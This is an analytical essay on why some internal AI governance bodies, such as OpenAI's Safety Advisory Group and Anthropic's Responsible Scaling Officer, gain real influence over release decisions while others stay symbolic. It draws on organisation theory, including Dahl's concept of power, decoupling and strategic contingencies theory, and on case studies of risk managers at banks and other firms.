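# What makes internal AI governance bodies influential rather than symbolic

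## The bodies inside AI companies and what influence means

An internal AI governance body is a group that a company assigns to oversee its decisions about AI, such as how dangerous a new model is, which safeguards it needs and whether to release it. The group may be a committee of directors, a panel of senior managers, a risk or audit department, or an ethics committee. Most of these forms are older than the AI industry. Banks and listed companies have long had risk committees and auditors, and universities have ethics committees that review research on human subjects. AI developers have adopted these forms unevenly and under various names.

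Two bodies with nearly the same charter can differ greatly in their effect on decisions. For example, two companies might each give a safety group the right to read test results before a release and send the chief executive a recommendation. In one, product managers ask for the group's view months ahead and plan the launch around its likely objections. In the other, the group gets the results two days before launch and writes a careful memo, and the company launches on the day it had already announced. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) similarly concludes that how much one widely used risk management structure reduces risk probably depends most on how a company implements it in practice. Organisation theorists trace such differences to how much other departments depend on a unit, chiefly to reduce uncertainty, to provide expertise they cannot replace and to do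 work that is central to their own.

### Types of governance body

The directors on a board committee usually work part-time and rely on managers for much of what they know, but their board can replace the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company (OpenAI, *Our structure*). Zico Kolter chairs it, and the Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, is joining. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, the committee can review management's decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update for the Paris AI summit that the committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

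A management safety group consists of senior employees from several departments. OpenAI's is called the Safety Advisory Group. The company's leadership appoints its members and chair, and members serve one-year terms. Before a release, the group receives a report on what the model can do and, where safeguards are needed, a second report on how well they work. It can rule that a model has crossed a danger threshold, ask for more testing, or recommend different conditions for the release. In doubtful cases, it also makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model, and OpenAI specifies that they may act without the group's participation.

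A risk function is a permanent team, often under a chief risk officer (CRO), that identifies and measures the risks the rest of the company takes and challenges the people taking them. It receives test results, incident reports and lists of known risks, and it reports to the chief executive and ideally also to a board committee. Its authority ranges from almost none to a veto. Few AI companies describe anything like it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described a similar post in detail, and it scored 75%.

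That post is the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and receives staff reports of possible violations. Internal experts draft a periodic Risk Report on the company's models, colleagues criticise the draft, and the officer and the chief executive then decide together whether the assessment is adequate. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards, but it must give explicit approval when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already impose similar risks.

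Internal auditors check whether the company's controls work as managers believe they do. A chief audit executive leads them and proposes a plan of audits for the board to approve. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, stress that auditors, unlike other staff, report directly to the board and should have unrestricted access to internal information. At an AI company, they could test the model itself, for example whether the filters block what they should; the systems around it, such as access controls and logging; or the governance arrangements, including whether anyone has overridden a release gate. Auditors report their findings, and others decide whether to release the model. Seven of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues examined scored 0% on involving internal audit.

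Ethics committees vary the most. Their members may be employees, outside academics or both, and they receive proposals, research plans or disputed cases. Most can only advise. Microsoft's Aether Committee, for example, advises the company's leadership on AI. Meta's Oversight Board, an external body, makes binding decisions about posts and accounts on Facebook and Instagram, but it has no binding power over which AI models Meta builds.

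### The three lines model

Companies in finance, aviation and other industries arrange these roles according to the three lines model, also known as the three lines of defence. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' version, which Schuett uses, the first line is the operating teams, which build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. At an AI company, this line consists of research leads, product managers and the executives above them. The second line is the risk function, which provides expertise to the first line, and monitors and challenges how it handles risk. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two. Both management and the auditors answer to a governing body, normally the board.

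The division exists because people who gain from a launch are poor judges of its dangers, and people who advise on a launch soon acquire a stake in their own advice. Each line is therefore checked by people with less to lose from bad news. Critics of the model doubt that the separation holds in practice. Schuett collects several weaknesses from the literature, including second-line staff who are too close to the profit-seekers and come to share their appetite for risk, or who lack the skill to challenge them. Risk staff may also not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Where several groups share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked for problems.

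There is little evidence on whether the model works, though it is widely used. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest research looked at audit alone, such as a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units that auditors had not visited. That sample was small, and the survey measured perceptions. Schuett also saw no sign in 2022 that the large AI developers had implemented the model.

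AI companies' current arrangements fit the three lines model only loosely. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does second-line work, but the leaders whose launches it reviews also choose its members. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does part of the second line's job by challenging risk assessments, and part of the first line's by approving, with the chief executive, the decisions based on them. This may well give the officer more influence than a pure adviser would have, but it also leaves fewer people whose only task is to object.

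### Bodies at four companies

The table lists the main bodies at four large developers. The OpenAI entries draw on the 2025 framework, the company's account of its structure, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The Anthropic entries follow the policy in effect from 8 July 2026. The Google DeepMind and Microsoft entries rely on descriptions the companies had published by early 2024, so the remits of those bodies may have changed.

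| Company | Body | Remit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Governs safety and security practices across OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Assesses model capabilities and safeguards; makes recommendations to leadership |
| OpenAI | Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Oversees systemic risk for the purposes of EU rules |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Implements the scaling policy; approves Risk Reports with the chief executive |
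| Anthropic | Board of Directors | Approves changes to the scaling policy; receives Risk Reports |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives briefings and Risk Reports; can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | Upholds the company's AI principles; recommends whether projects should proceed |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council | Works on extreme risks from future, more general AI systems |
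| Microsoft | Aether Committee | Advises leadership on the challenges and opportunities of AI |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is unusual because it stands outside Anthropic's management. Its trustees hold no equity in the company, and Anthropic (2026) describes the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The Trust also elects directors, four of the seven according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It gained its rights over external reviews recently, in a revision of the policy on 29 April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

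In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, after its Astra model came near the "critical" threshold for hacking ability, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That month there was also a dispute over whether OpenAI still had a Preparedness team, the staff who assess catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains. The Safety Advisory Group could keep its formal remit either way, but it works from written reports and would have much less to go on if the people who write them were dispersed.

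### Influence

A governance body's name and remit do not reveal what it changes. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl defined one person as having power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something the second would not otherwise do. In his example, someone who stands on a street corner and silently commands every car to keep to the right has no power over the drivers, even though they all comply, because they would have kept right anyway. A police officer who turns the same cars off their route does have power over the drivers.

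Dahl also expressed the idea as a difference between two probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that a chief executive postpones a release when the safety group recommends it, and p₂ the probability that the executive postpones in the same circumstances without the recommendation. The group's power over that decision is then p₁ − p₂. Suppose an executive postpones 90% of the time when one group recommends it, but would have postponed 85% of the time without the recommendation. That group's power is 0.05. At another company, the executive postpones only 40% of the time when the group recommends it, but would otherwise have postponed 5% of the time. The second group's power is 0.35, seven times as great, even though the executive follows its recommendations less often.

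A governance body's influence is the difference between what the company decides and what it would have decided if the body didn't exist. This is a little wider than Dahl's comparison between a recommendation and silence, because it includes changes people make in anticipation of the body's response. Engineers who expect an objection, for example, may add safeguards before the body meets. If the body then approves the release without comment, a count of its objections would miss those safeguards. A body can also influence decisions for the worse, such as when its approval reassures managers about a launch they would otherwise have postponed.

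Formal authority is different from influence, though it may be a source of it. Dahl called the resources a person can draw on the *base* of power and regarded the base as inert until someone uses it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release and the Safety Advisory Group cannot, but the committee does not necessarily change more decisions. The group reads the evidence on every launch the framework covers, while teams can still change their plans.

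Activity is an equally poor guide to influence. When Dahl tried to rank United States senators by their influence on votes, one difficulty was what he called the chameleon, a senator who guesses which side will win and joins it. A chameleon would rank near the top without having swayed anyone. Similarly, a safety group that meets weekly, reviews every model and endorses whatever the company was about to do would look influential because its recommendations always match the company's decisions, even though it changes none of them.

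Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined Anthropic's Trust in July 2026, and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the company's planned stock market listing to put its governance structure under increasing pressure. Prominent trustees may be harder for managers to ignore, but their appointment and the public attention it attracts do not by themselves show that the Trust has delayed any model's release or improved its safeguards.

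### Decoupling

Companies often keep a body that has no influence, even though it costs money. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, two sociologists, explained why in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations adopt departments, job titles and procedures partly because society regards these as proper, whether or not they help with the work. In one of their examples, a bus company must serve its required routes even if few passengers use them. An organisation with the expected structures can get money and support more easily, and it has an answer ready when someone questions its conduct.

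But structures that please outsiders can get in the way of the work, and different outsiders want incompatible things. Organisations usually respond by keeping the official structure and letting the actual work run separately from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers leave goals vague and delegate the details to professionals. They also avoid close inspection, which might expose the gap and damage the organisation's standing. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because everyone involved can sincerely assume that the others are doing their jobs.

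A symbolic safety committee can serve an AI company in this way. It reassures customers and legislators and helps recruit researchers who worry about the technology, without delaying launches. Legal rules may add to the reward, since the EU and California now attach duties to developers' published safety frameworks, and outsiders can read a framework far more easily than they can watch a release decision. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks hedge significant steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "as appropriate", and that it is often unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. Such wording would suit a decoupled company, but also a sincere one that does not yet know which tests and safeguards will work. Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored documents rather than practice, which can be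 better or worse than the paperwork. Meyer and Rowan offered a theory with illustrations, which gives reason to suspect decoupling but does not estimate how common it is.

The kind of inspection a company accepts matters more here than the amount. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but the review doesn't cover substantive outcomes. The reviewer can confirm that the right people received the Risk Report on time, but a report that arrived on time and changed nothing would still pass. Anthropic has also committed to sharing the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, and OpenAI's staff can request a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material. Those employees can compare the advice with what the company then did, which neither a charter nor a procedural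 review shows.

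## Why some departments have more power than others

Departments at the same level of an organisation chart have the same formal authority, but they seldom have an equal say in what the organisation does. The most widely used explanation for this difference developed from a study of a French factory where a small group of repair workers had power over almost everyone else.

### Crozier's tobacco factories

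In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the sociologist Michel Crozier described the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly. Rules governed nearly everything. Production workers, for example, moved between jobs by seniority. The exception was the machines, which kept breaking down for reasons nobody knew. Only the maintenance workers, about a dozen highly skilled people in each workshop, could repair them, so both the machine operators and the managers depended on this group to keep the factory running. *Horizontal Power Differences* (O'Byrne, 1996) describes the maintenance workers' power as well beyond their official position.

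The maintenance workers also took care to remain necessary. They repaired machines by rule of thumb, destroyed written material about maintenance and kept their knowledge from the operators and other engineers. Crozier considered this a rational way to make the most of their situation. According to Clark's reconstruction of the argument in *Theorising organisational power and politics* (1978), a group gains power when it makes others more dependent on it while becoming less dependent on them. Crozier traced the factories' main conflict, between maintenance and production, to this imbalance in dependence.

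The factories were an unusually simple case because breakdowns were almost the only unpredictable events in them. Most organisations face many kinds of uncertainty, and several departments deal with them. Researchers had to extend Crozier's idea before they could use it to compare those departments.

### The strategic contingencies theory

David Hickson, a British organisation theorist, first came across the idea in a textbook footnote about Crozier's forthcoming book. As he recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), he proposed that a new research team at the University of Alberta develop and test it. The team's five members added ideas from David Mechanic, who had argued that people who are hard to replace can have power over their superiors, and from Joan Woodward, who had found that in each type of factory one function mattered most to success.

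*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) traces power to the division of labour rather than to the personalities of managers. Once an organisation splits its work between departments, each needs things from the others, but to different degrees. The sociologist Richard Emerson had already defined A's power over B as B's dependence on A, and argued that this dependence falls when B can get what it needs elsewhere.

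In the theory, a contingency is something one department needs that another department's work affects. For example, a brewery's bottling hall needs beer of the right quality at the right time, so the brewers control a contingency for it. A department becomes powerful by controlling contingencies that matter to many other departments or to the organisation's main output. Three conditions produce such control: coping with uncertainty, low substitutability and centrality.

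**Coping with uncertainty.** Uncertainty is a lack of information about future events, which makes the results of decisions hard to predict. It can arise in an organisation's supplies, its work or its sales. A department can cope with it in three ways. Suppose a brewery fears a bad barley harvest. Its purchasing department can prevent a shortage by signing long contracts with growers in several regions. It can forecast the shortage, giving the brewers time to change their plans. Or it can absorb the shortage after the harvest fails by finding barley elsewhere. In each case the brewers can carry on almost as though the supply were certain.

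A department gains power by coping with uncertainty, not merely facing it, because coping gives other departments this near-certainty. If the purchasing department faced the same harvests but could do nothing about them, it would pass any shortage on to the brewers. Its job would be difficult, but the brewers would have no reason to defer to it.

*Power within organizations*, a blog post, describes a survey in which the American sociologist Charles Perrow and his team asked 2,633 people at twelve manufacturing firms which departments had the most power. Perrow expected research and development to be powerful in firms whose technical work was unpredictable. But sales came first in ten of the firms, and research almost always came last. Doing uncertain work was evidently not enough to make a department powerful, although the survey does not show whether the research departments lacked power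 because they coped badly with the uncertainty or for some other reason.

**Substitutability.** A department is substitutable if someone else could easily do its work. Lucas (1983), in *Organizational Power and the Information Services Department*, gives the example of in-house lawyers. If an outside firm can provide all their services at an acceptable cost, the legal department is unlikely to be powerful. Written procedures also make a department more substitutable, because they allow other people to do its work. Departments that cope by prevention therefore have an incentive not to make their work routine. In the tobacco factories, a preventive maintenance schedule would have made breakdowns rarer, but it would also have taken away much of the maintenance workers' power.

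Hickson and colleagues divided **centrality** into pervasiveness, which is how many other departments a department's work connects to, and immediacy, which is how quickly the organisation's main output would suffer if that work stopped. A department can be high on one and low on the other. O'Byrne points out that a finance department reaches every other department through the budget, but that the factory could keep producing for some time if budgeting stopped. An office that orders raw materials may deal with few departments, but if it stopped ordering, the factory would halt as soon as the stock ran out.

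Hickson and colleagues expected control to come from these conditions in combination, but did not specify how they combine. A department gains little from coping with uncertainty if nobody relies on the result or if anyone else could do it. Hickson later wrote that the paper was popular because it put the intuitively obvious into a usable form. That is a fair description, and it makes the tests more important, because people can easily accept an intuitive theory without evidence.

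### The test in breweries and packaging factories

Hinings and colleagues, largely the same team, published the first test in 1974. They chose small breweries and then packaging factories because these had the same few, easily understood departments. They studied 28 departments, four in each of seven firms, through interviews and questionnaires. They measured how much influence managers attributed to each department and how far it took part in decisions, and compared these with measures of the three conditions.

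Coping with uncertainty had the strongest relationship with power, followed by immediacy, the difficulty of replacing the department, and then pervasiveness. Production departments were the most powerful and accounting departments the least.

Coping well with uncertainty was not enough by itself to make a department powerful. According to Lucas's summary of the findings, powerful departments tended to have high or moderate scores on more than one condition. Immediacy had its greatest effect when the urgent work also reduced uncertainty for others. A department that could halt the factory within a day was less powerful if its work was entirely predictable.

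The sample limits what one can conclude because its 28 departments were of only four kinds, each observed seven times in similar firms. Production may have ranked first because it coped well and its work was urgent, or because making beer is a brewery's main purpose. The measures also have the same weakness as Dahl's ranking of senators, since a department can be on the winning side of a decision without having changed it.

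### Later tests in factories, universities and clinics

Lucas applied the theory to computing departments, which in the early 1980s seemed likely to gain power as companies came to rely on them. In the study, 136 managers at 40 plants belonging to three multinational companies rated five departments, including their own, on scales from 1 to 7. Computing came last, although Lucas had expected it to score highly. Its average rating for power was 3.43, compared with 5.70 for production.

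The managers said computing helped them cope with uncertainty in general. But they thought its work was routine, considered it the second easiest department to replace and reported few connections with it. This fits the earlier finding that coping alone is not enough. Lucas suspected that the managers underestimated their dependence because they noticed the computers mainly when something went wrong. If so, a department can control an important contingency and gain little power from it because nobody notices.

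Across the five departments, coping again had the strongest relationship with power and influence. Part of that result may come from the questionnaire, because Lucas's power scale included questions about preventing disruptions and solving problems, which are close to the definition of coping. The influence scale, which covered decisions on pricing, new products and similar matters, avoids this overlap. However, the same managers judged both the conditions and the influence, so a manager who admired a department could have rated it higher on everything. Lucas also proposed that the theory include closeness to the organisation's mission, which would explain why production came first in both studies.

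Results outside manufacturing are mixed. Irit Cohen and Ran Lachman (1988) studied 27 units in nine Israeli health clinics, where professional and non-professional staff worked side by side. Pervasiveness and coping with uncertainty were both associated with power. After accounting for these, the researchers found no significant effect of how hard a unit was to replace or of its level of professional training. In the factories, pervasiveness had ranked last. Cohen and Lachman suggested that the clinics' workflow might explain the differences.

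*The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) compared two versions of the theory, using questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities. In the modified version, the strength of the link between the conditions and power depends on how much a department controls a strategic contingency. The evidence only partly supported this version.

The most serious challenge to the theory came from Lachman's 1989 study of health care units. Earlier tests had measured the conditions and power only once, so they could not show which caused the other. Lachman measured both twice over two years. At each point, units that scored highly on the conditions had more power, as the theory predicts. But a unit's power at the start was the best predictor of its power at the end, and once Lachman accounted for it, changes in the conditions did not predict later power.

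Lachman suggested that coping with uncertainty, being central and being hard to replace might be signs of a department's power rather than its sources. A department that is already powerful may, for instance, be able to claim the urgent and interesting work for itself. O'Byrne compares explaining power by these traits to discovering that rich people have wealth, which is true but doesn't tell us how they became rich.

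This evidence is not enough to abandon the theory. Two years may be too short for a department's reputation to reflect a change in its work. O'Byrne thinks this plausible, because an organisation's shared view of what matters changes slowly. The study also had little chance of detecting the conditions' effect if they changed little between the two measurements. Still, the finding weakens any claim that giving a new body the right work will soon make it influential.

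### University budgets

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, two American organisation theorists, came closer to measuring influence by studying money. Their two 1974 papers examined 29 departments at the University of Illinois over 13 years. Department heads rated the power of every department, and the researchers counted each department's seats on important university committees. The two kinds of measure agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.62.

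Both teaching workload and power helped predict a department's share of the general budget. The more powerful a department was, the less closely its budget followed its workload and student demand over time. Powerful departments therefore had some protection from budget cuts when they lost students.

The departments' power came mainly from outside grants. A department's rated power had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of its staff paid from restricted funds, such as research grants, but only 0.14 with the amount of undergraduate teaching it did. Department heads' opinions of what mattered most to the university were a poor guide to which departments had power, since on average the heads ranked undergraduate numbers above outside grants.

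This theory differs slightly from that of Hickson and colleagues because it attributes power to supplying resources. The two are compatible if one treats future income as an uncertainty. A physics department that reliably wins grants helps the university cope with an unpredictable budget, and other departments can't easily take its place.

Power also mattered more for resources that were scarce and important. Graduate fellowships, which department heads considered the scarcest and most critical resource, correlated at 0.58 with rated power, compared with 0.15 for summer fellowships for staff. Hills and Mahoney (1978), in *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, found a similar pattern in 30 units of the University of Minnesota. In good years, extra money mostly followed workload and previous budgets. In the lean years from 1971 to 1974, the strongest predictor was whether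 a unit had an external advisory board. A governance body's influence may therefore be easier to judge from how it fares when its advice requires others to give something up than from how often it succeeds in routine business.

The budget studies disagree on some points. Pfeffer and William Moore found stronger effects of power at the poorer of two University of California campuses, as expected. Ellen Chaffee's replication at Stanford also found an effect, but a smaller one than at Illinois. At Minnesota, having committee seats was associated with no extra money for a unit in lean years and slightly less in good ones, although such seats had been one of the main measures of power at Illinois. Committee seats may therefore matter much more at some universities than at others.

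### Adding or multiplying the conditions

Whether strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another affects which bodies are likely to be powerful. Suppose an AI company has two governance bodies, each scored from 1 to 5 on each condition. The evaluation team is average on all of them. The ethics committee is good at foreseeing public objections and has knowledge that nobody else in the company has, but almost no one's work passes through it.

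| Body | Coping | Difficulty of replacement | Centrality | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Ethics committee | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 20 |

If the conditions' scores should be added, the ethics committee is more powerful than the evaluation team, by 10 to 9, because its expertise compensates for its low centrality. The evaluation team is more powerful, by 27 to 20, if the scores should be multiplied, because the committee's low centrality then reduces the value of everything else it has.

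Whether the conditions add or multiply also affects how a company should strengthen the committee. If they add, raising its coping from 4 to 5 helps as much as raising its centrality from 1 to 2. If they multiply, the first change raises the committee's score from 20 to 25, while the second raises it from 20 to 40. A company that believes the conditions multiply should therefore work on a body's weakest condition first.

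The evidence leans towards the view that the conditions for power roughly multiply each other's effects. Hinings and colleagues found that coping well with uncertainty was not enough without support from other conditions, and Lucas's computing departments had little power despite the help they gave. The Israeli clinics fit less well, because being hard to replace made no difference to power there, and it should have made some if the conditions multiplied.

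The products are only an illustration, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. On a scale from 3 to 7, the same judgements would give the evaluation team 5, 5 and 5 (a product of 125) and the ethics committee 6, 7 and 3 (a product of 126), which would put the committee ahead. A better test is whether an improvement in coping goes with a larger gain in power among central departments than among peripheral ones. Testing that reliably would take many more than 28 departments.

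### Who decides what is critical

All these calculations assume that everyone knows which contingencies are critical. In *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, the sociologist Stewart Clegg objected that Hickson and colleagues had explained managers' influence while taking the surrounding arrangement of power for granted. Their theory might predict which department wins an argument about production delays, but it cannot explain why the organisation treats delays as critical and, say, injuries as minor.

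Clegg compared power in organisations to chess, in a passage that Clark discusses. A piece's power can be explained by its position on the board, but a queen reaches good positions because the rules let it move further than a pawn. Similarly, a department may owe its position to rules that already favour it. For Clegg, the rules of a capitalist firm come from its need to make a profit. That need determines which issues people consider proper to debate, and some issues never come up.

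Clegg looked for these assumptions in recorded conversations on a building site. The people there thought the project was failing, and their complaints revealed what they believed a successful organisation should do. Such recordings can show which assumptions people share, but it is harder to show that those assumptions determine who wins a particular dispute. Clark concludes that Clegg's questions are more valuable than his answers.

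Cathy Enz (1986) turned part of this objection into something researchers can study. She argued that departments gain power by defining the organisation's problems as well as solving them, and that departments whose values resemble senior management's have an advantage. O'Byrne found a similar pattern in case studies of three young companies. Employees inferred what was critical from what their leaders did and talked about, and the departments responsible for those things gained standing.

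Hickson and colleagues, however, set out to explain differences between departments, not the whole distribution of power in a firm. Which problems are critical is also not entirely a matter of opinion. If a brewery can't sell its beer, its managers will eventually notice, whatever they value. In *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* (1981), Donald Hambrick found that executives tended to be powerful if they dealt with the main demand that their industry's environment imposed.

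This reply is weaker for a body that oversees risk. Falling sales hurt the company itself, while many of the harms from an unsafe product fall on other people, perhaps much later. If an AI company's leaders regard a missed launch date as critical and harm to outsiders as remote, a safety group can be very good at foreseeing that harm and still gain little power. The theory would correctly predict the group's weakness, but explaining it would require asking who set the company's priorities.

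### How powerful departments stay powerful

In principle, power that comes from solving problems should move when the problems change. Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It* (1977), valued internal politics because it shifts power towards the people who can deal with the organisation's actual circumstances. But they also argued that powerful groups can use rules, centralised control and information systems to turn a temporary advantage into lasting authority. These arrangements then hide changes that the organisation needs to notice.

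Powerful departments at the University of Illinois had benefited from a link between budgets and student numbers. When students began moving to less powerful departments, the university issued a directive that cut the link. The organisation theorist Louis Pondy, who reported the episode in 1977, took it as evidence that the powerful could change the rules in their own favour.

Departments can also influence how much uncertainty an organization faces. Crozier's maintenance workers kept others from understanding breakdowns by removing information from the files. *Power within organizations* reports that Perrow suspected departments in industrial firms of doing something similar over ten or fifteen years. They could exaggerate an uncertainty they already handled well, or steer the firm towards activities in which they would control the important uncertainties. A sales department, for example,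 might favour products that depend heavily on selling. Its power would then appear to result from the firm's circumstances, even though the department had helped to choose them.

A department can stay powerful without being entrenched. A brewery's production department, for example, may stay on top for decades because brewing remains difficult and urgent. Lachman found that power persisted whether or not the conditions behind it changed, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation, but the study covered only one set of health care units over a short period.

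A new governance body finds it harder to gain power because the departments it is supposed to influence are usually already entrenched, and they may control the budgets, committees and information it needs. It may have to handle an uncertainty that these departments already see as their own problem before they give it a say in anything else.

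## Reducing uncertainty for decision-makers

A new governance body can gain influence among established departments by helping executives answer a question they must settle but can't settle alone. In the studies of breweries and computing departments, coping with uncertainty was the factor most strongly related to power, but those studies observed each company only once. Researchers who followed risk managers for several years have described how useful answers lead to influence and why many fail to.

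### From a useful answer to influence

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model in eight weeks, and an early test suggests it may be good at breaking into computer networks. Before then, the executives must decide whether to release it to everyone, add filters that block hacking requests, or postpone the launch. Neither they nor the product managers know how capable the model is or how well the filters work.

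The safety group tests the model and finds that it can break into small, poorly defended networks but not well-defended ones, and that the filters stop nearly all attempts to use it this way. The executives can act on these findings, which are also more persuasive than a bare recommendation to add the filters. Callander, Lambert and Matouschek (2021) argue that experts' power comes from the extra information they provide rather than from their recommendations, because that information changes what decision-makers believe about their other options. Here the executives also learn what would probably happen if they launched the model without filters.

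Other staff then plan around the group's answer. Engineers set aside time to build the filters, and sales staff tell customers which requests the model will refuse. When the company develops its next model, product managers ask for the group's view before they announce a date, because a late objection would upset many people's plans. The group therefore hears about the launch earlier, when plans are easier to change, and has more influence over it.

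*From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) describes an example of such planning at a bank that lends in emerging markets. The chief credit officer kept a mental list of trends that would show a market turning, and discussed them with the bank's deal-makers. When the deal-makers saw those trends, they already knew the officer would restrict lending.

Suppose the executives think there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous without filters. They value an unfiltered launch at 10 if the model is safe and −50 if it is dangerous. They value a filtered launch at 6 in either case, because the filters also block some legitimate customers. Without a test, an unfiltered launch has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so they use the filters and get 6. A perfect test would let them drop the filters whenever the model is safe, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1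 × 6 = 9.6. The test is therefore worth 9.6 − 6 = 3.6 to them.

The test has this value only because its result can change the decision. Nine times out of ten, the result leads executives to drop safety filters they would otherwise have kept. A safety group that reduces uncertainty can therefore be very influential without slowing anything down.

### Tools that managers came to rely on

*How do risk managers become influential?* (2014) is the closest study of that question. In it, Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo followed two British banks for five years. Earlier accounting research had explained experts' influence mainly by reporting structures and personal connections. The three researchers examined both personal connections and toolmaking, their term for how risk managers adopted, used and reworked tools such as reports. They treated a bank as a marketplace in which experts compete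 for decision-makers' attention.

Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013), in *How experts gain influence*, call the two banks Saxon and Anglo. On paper, the banks' risk groups had the same influence. In practice, Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own areas of expertise. The article attributes the difference to four competencies:

- **Trailblazing** is finding new issues on which the experts can help. Saxon's risk managers regularly looked inside and outside the bank for important problems to which they could apply a risk perspective.
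- **Toolmaking** is putting expertise into a form that other people can use. At Saxon, one such tool was a quarterly risk report.
- **Teamwork** is including other people's knowledge. Saxon's risk managers built business managers' insights into the tools, but kept control of how the tools were designed and used.
- **Translation** is making sure that everyone can understand the findings.

These competencies roughly match the steps in the AI example. Risk managers find the question through trailblazing and use the other three to make the answer usable. A quarterly report also lets their view inform decisions at meetings they don't attend. Colleagues continued to need Saxon's risk managers because the risk managers kept control of the tools' design.

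Anglo's risk managers were strong in only some of the four competencies. Expertise alone gave them little influence outside their own field, much as unpredictable technical work gave research departments little influence in Perrow's industrial firms. Mikes and colleagues say two competencies may be enough in some companies, because an expert's role has to fit the company's strategy and structure.

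Two banks are a small sample from which to draw a list of competencies. Influence may also explain some of what the researchers saw at Saxon, since managers are more willing to help design a report if the people producing it are already influential. Five years of observation reduces this problem compared with a single survey, but doesn't remove it.

Mikes (2014), in *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer*, describes a similar development at Electroworks, a Canadian power company. Four consulting firms in turn had interviewed its managers and mapped its risks, each charging about a quarter of a million dollars. According to the later chief risk officer, nothing happened as a result. That officer, originally the head of internal audit, then took over the work with a team of two.

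The risk team ran workshops in which managers voted anonymously on how likely and how serious each risk was and how well the company controlled it. They discussed their differences and voted again until they agreed. The risk team and the investment planning department also designed a template for engineers who wanted money for a project. It required them to estimate how much risk the project would remove per dollar, and the company ranked proposals by the result. By 2004 the engineers and senior managers were so used to this that the company dissolved the investment planning department but kept the risk team and the template.

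The consultants had also produced risk maps, but managers had no need to use them, whereas engineers needed the template every year to get their projects funded. Electroworks and a toymaker in the same study later moved their risk officers further from the chief executive in the reporting hierarchy, and Mikes found that neither officer's reach or influence changed. Mikes chose these companies because their risk officers seemed successful, so we can't learn from these cases how often the same approach fails. They do suggest that a body can be influential without a large staff or a high position once other people's routine decisions depend on its tools.

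### Measurement and judgement

Risk staff can answer executives' questions with measurements or with informed opinions about the future. For the 2011 paper, Mikes compared two large banks, Fraser Bank and Goethebank (both pseudonyms), through 75 interviews, then held 53 more at five other banks between 2006 and 2010. Mikes called the belief that staff can measure more and more risks *quantitative enthusiasm*, and the view that measurements show trends at best and experienced people must judge the rest *quantitative scepticism*.

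Fraser Bank's risk staff were enthusiasts for risk models. They first modelled market risk, then loans, and then operational risks such as computer failures. They combined the results into one figure, economic capital, which estimates the largest loss a business is likely to suffer. At a 99% confidence level over one year, for example, a business should lose more than its economic capital in only one year out of a hundred. Fraser used the figure to judge its business units' performance and to set pay, so the risk staff influenced many decisions they took no part in.

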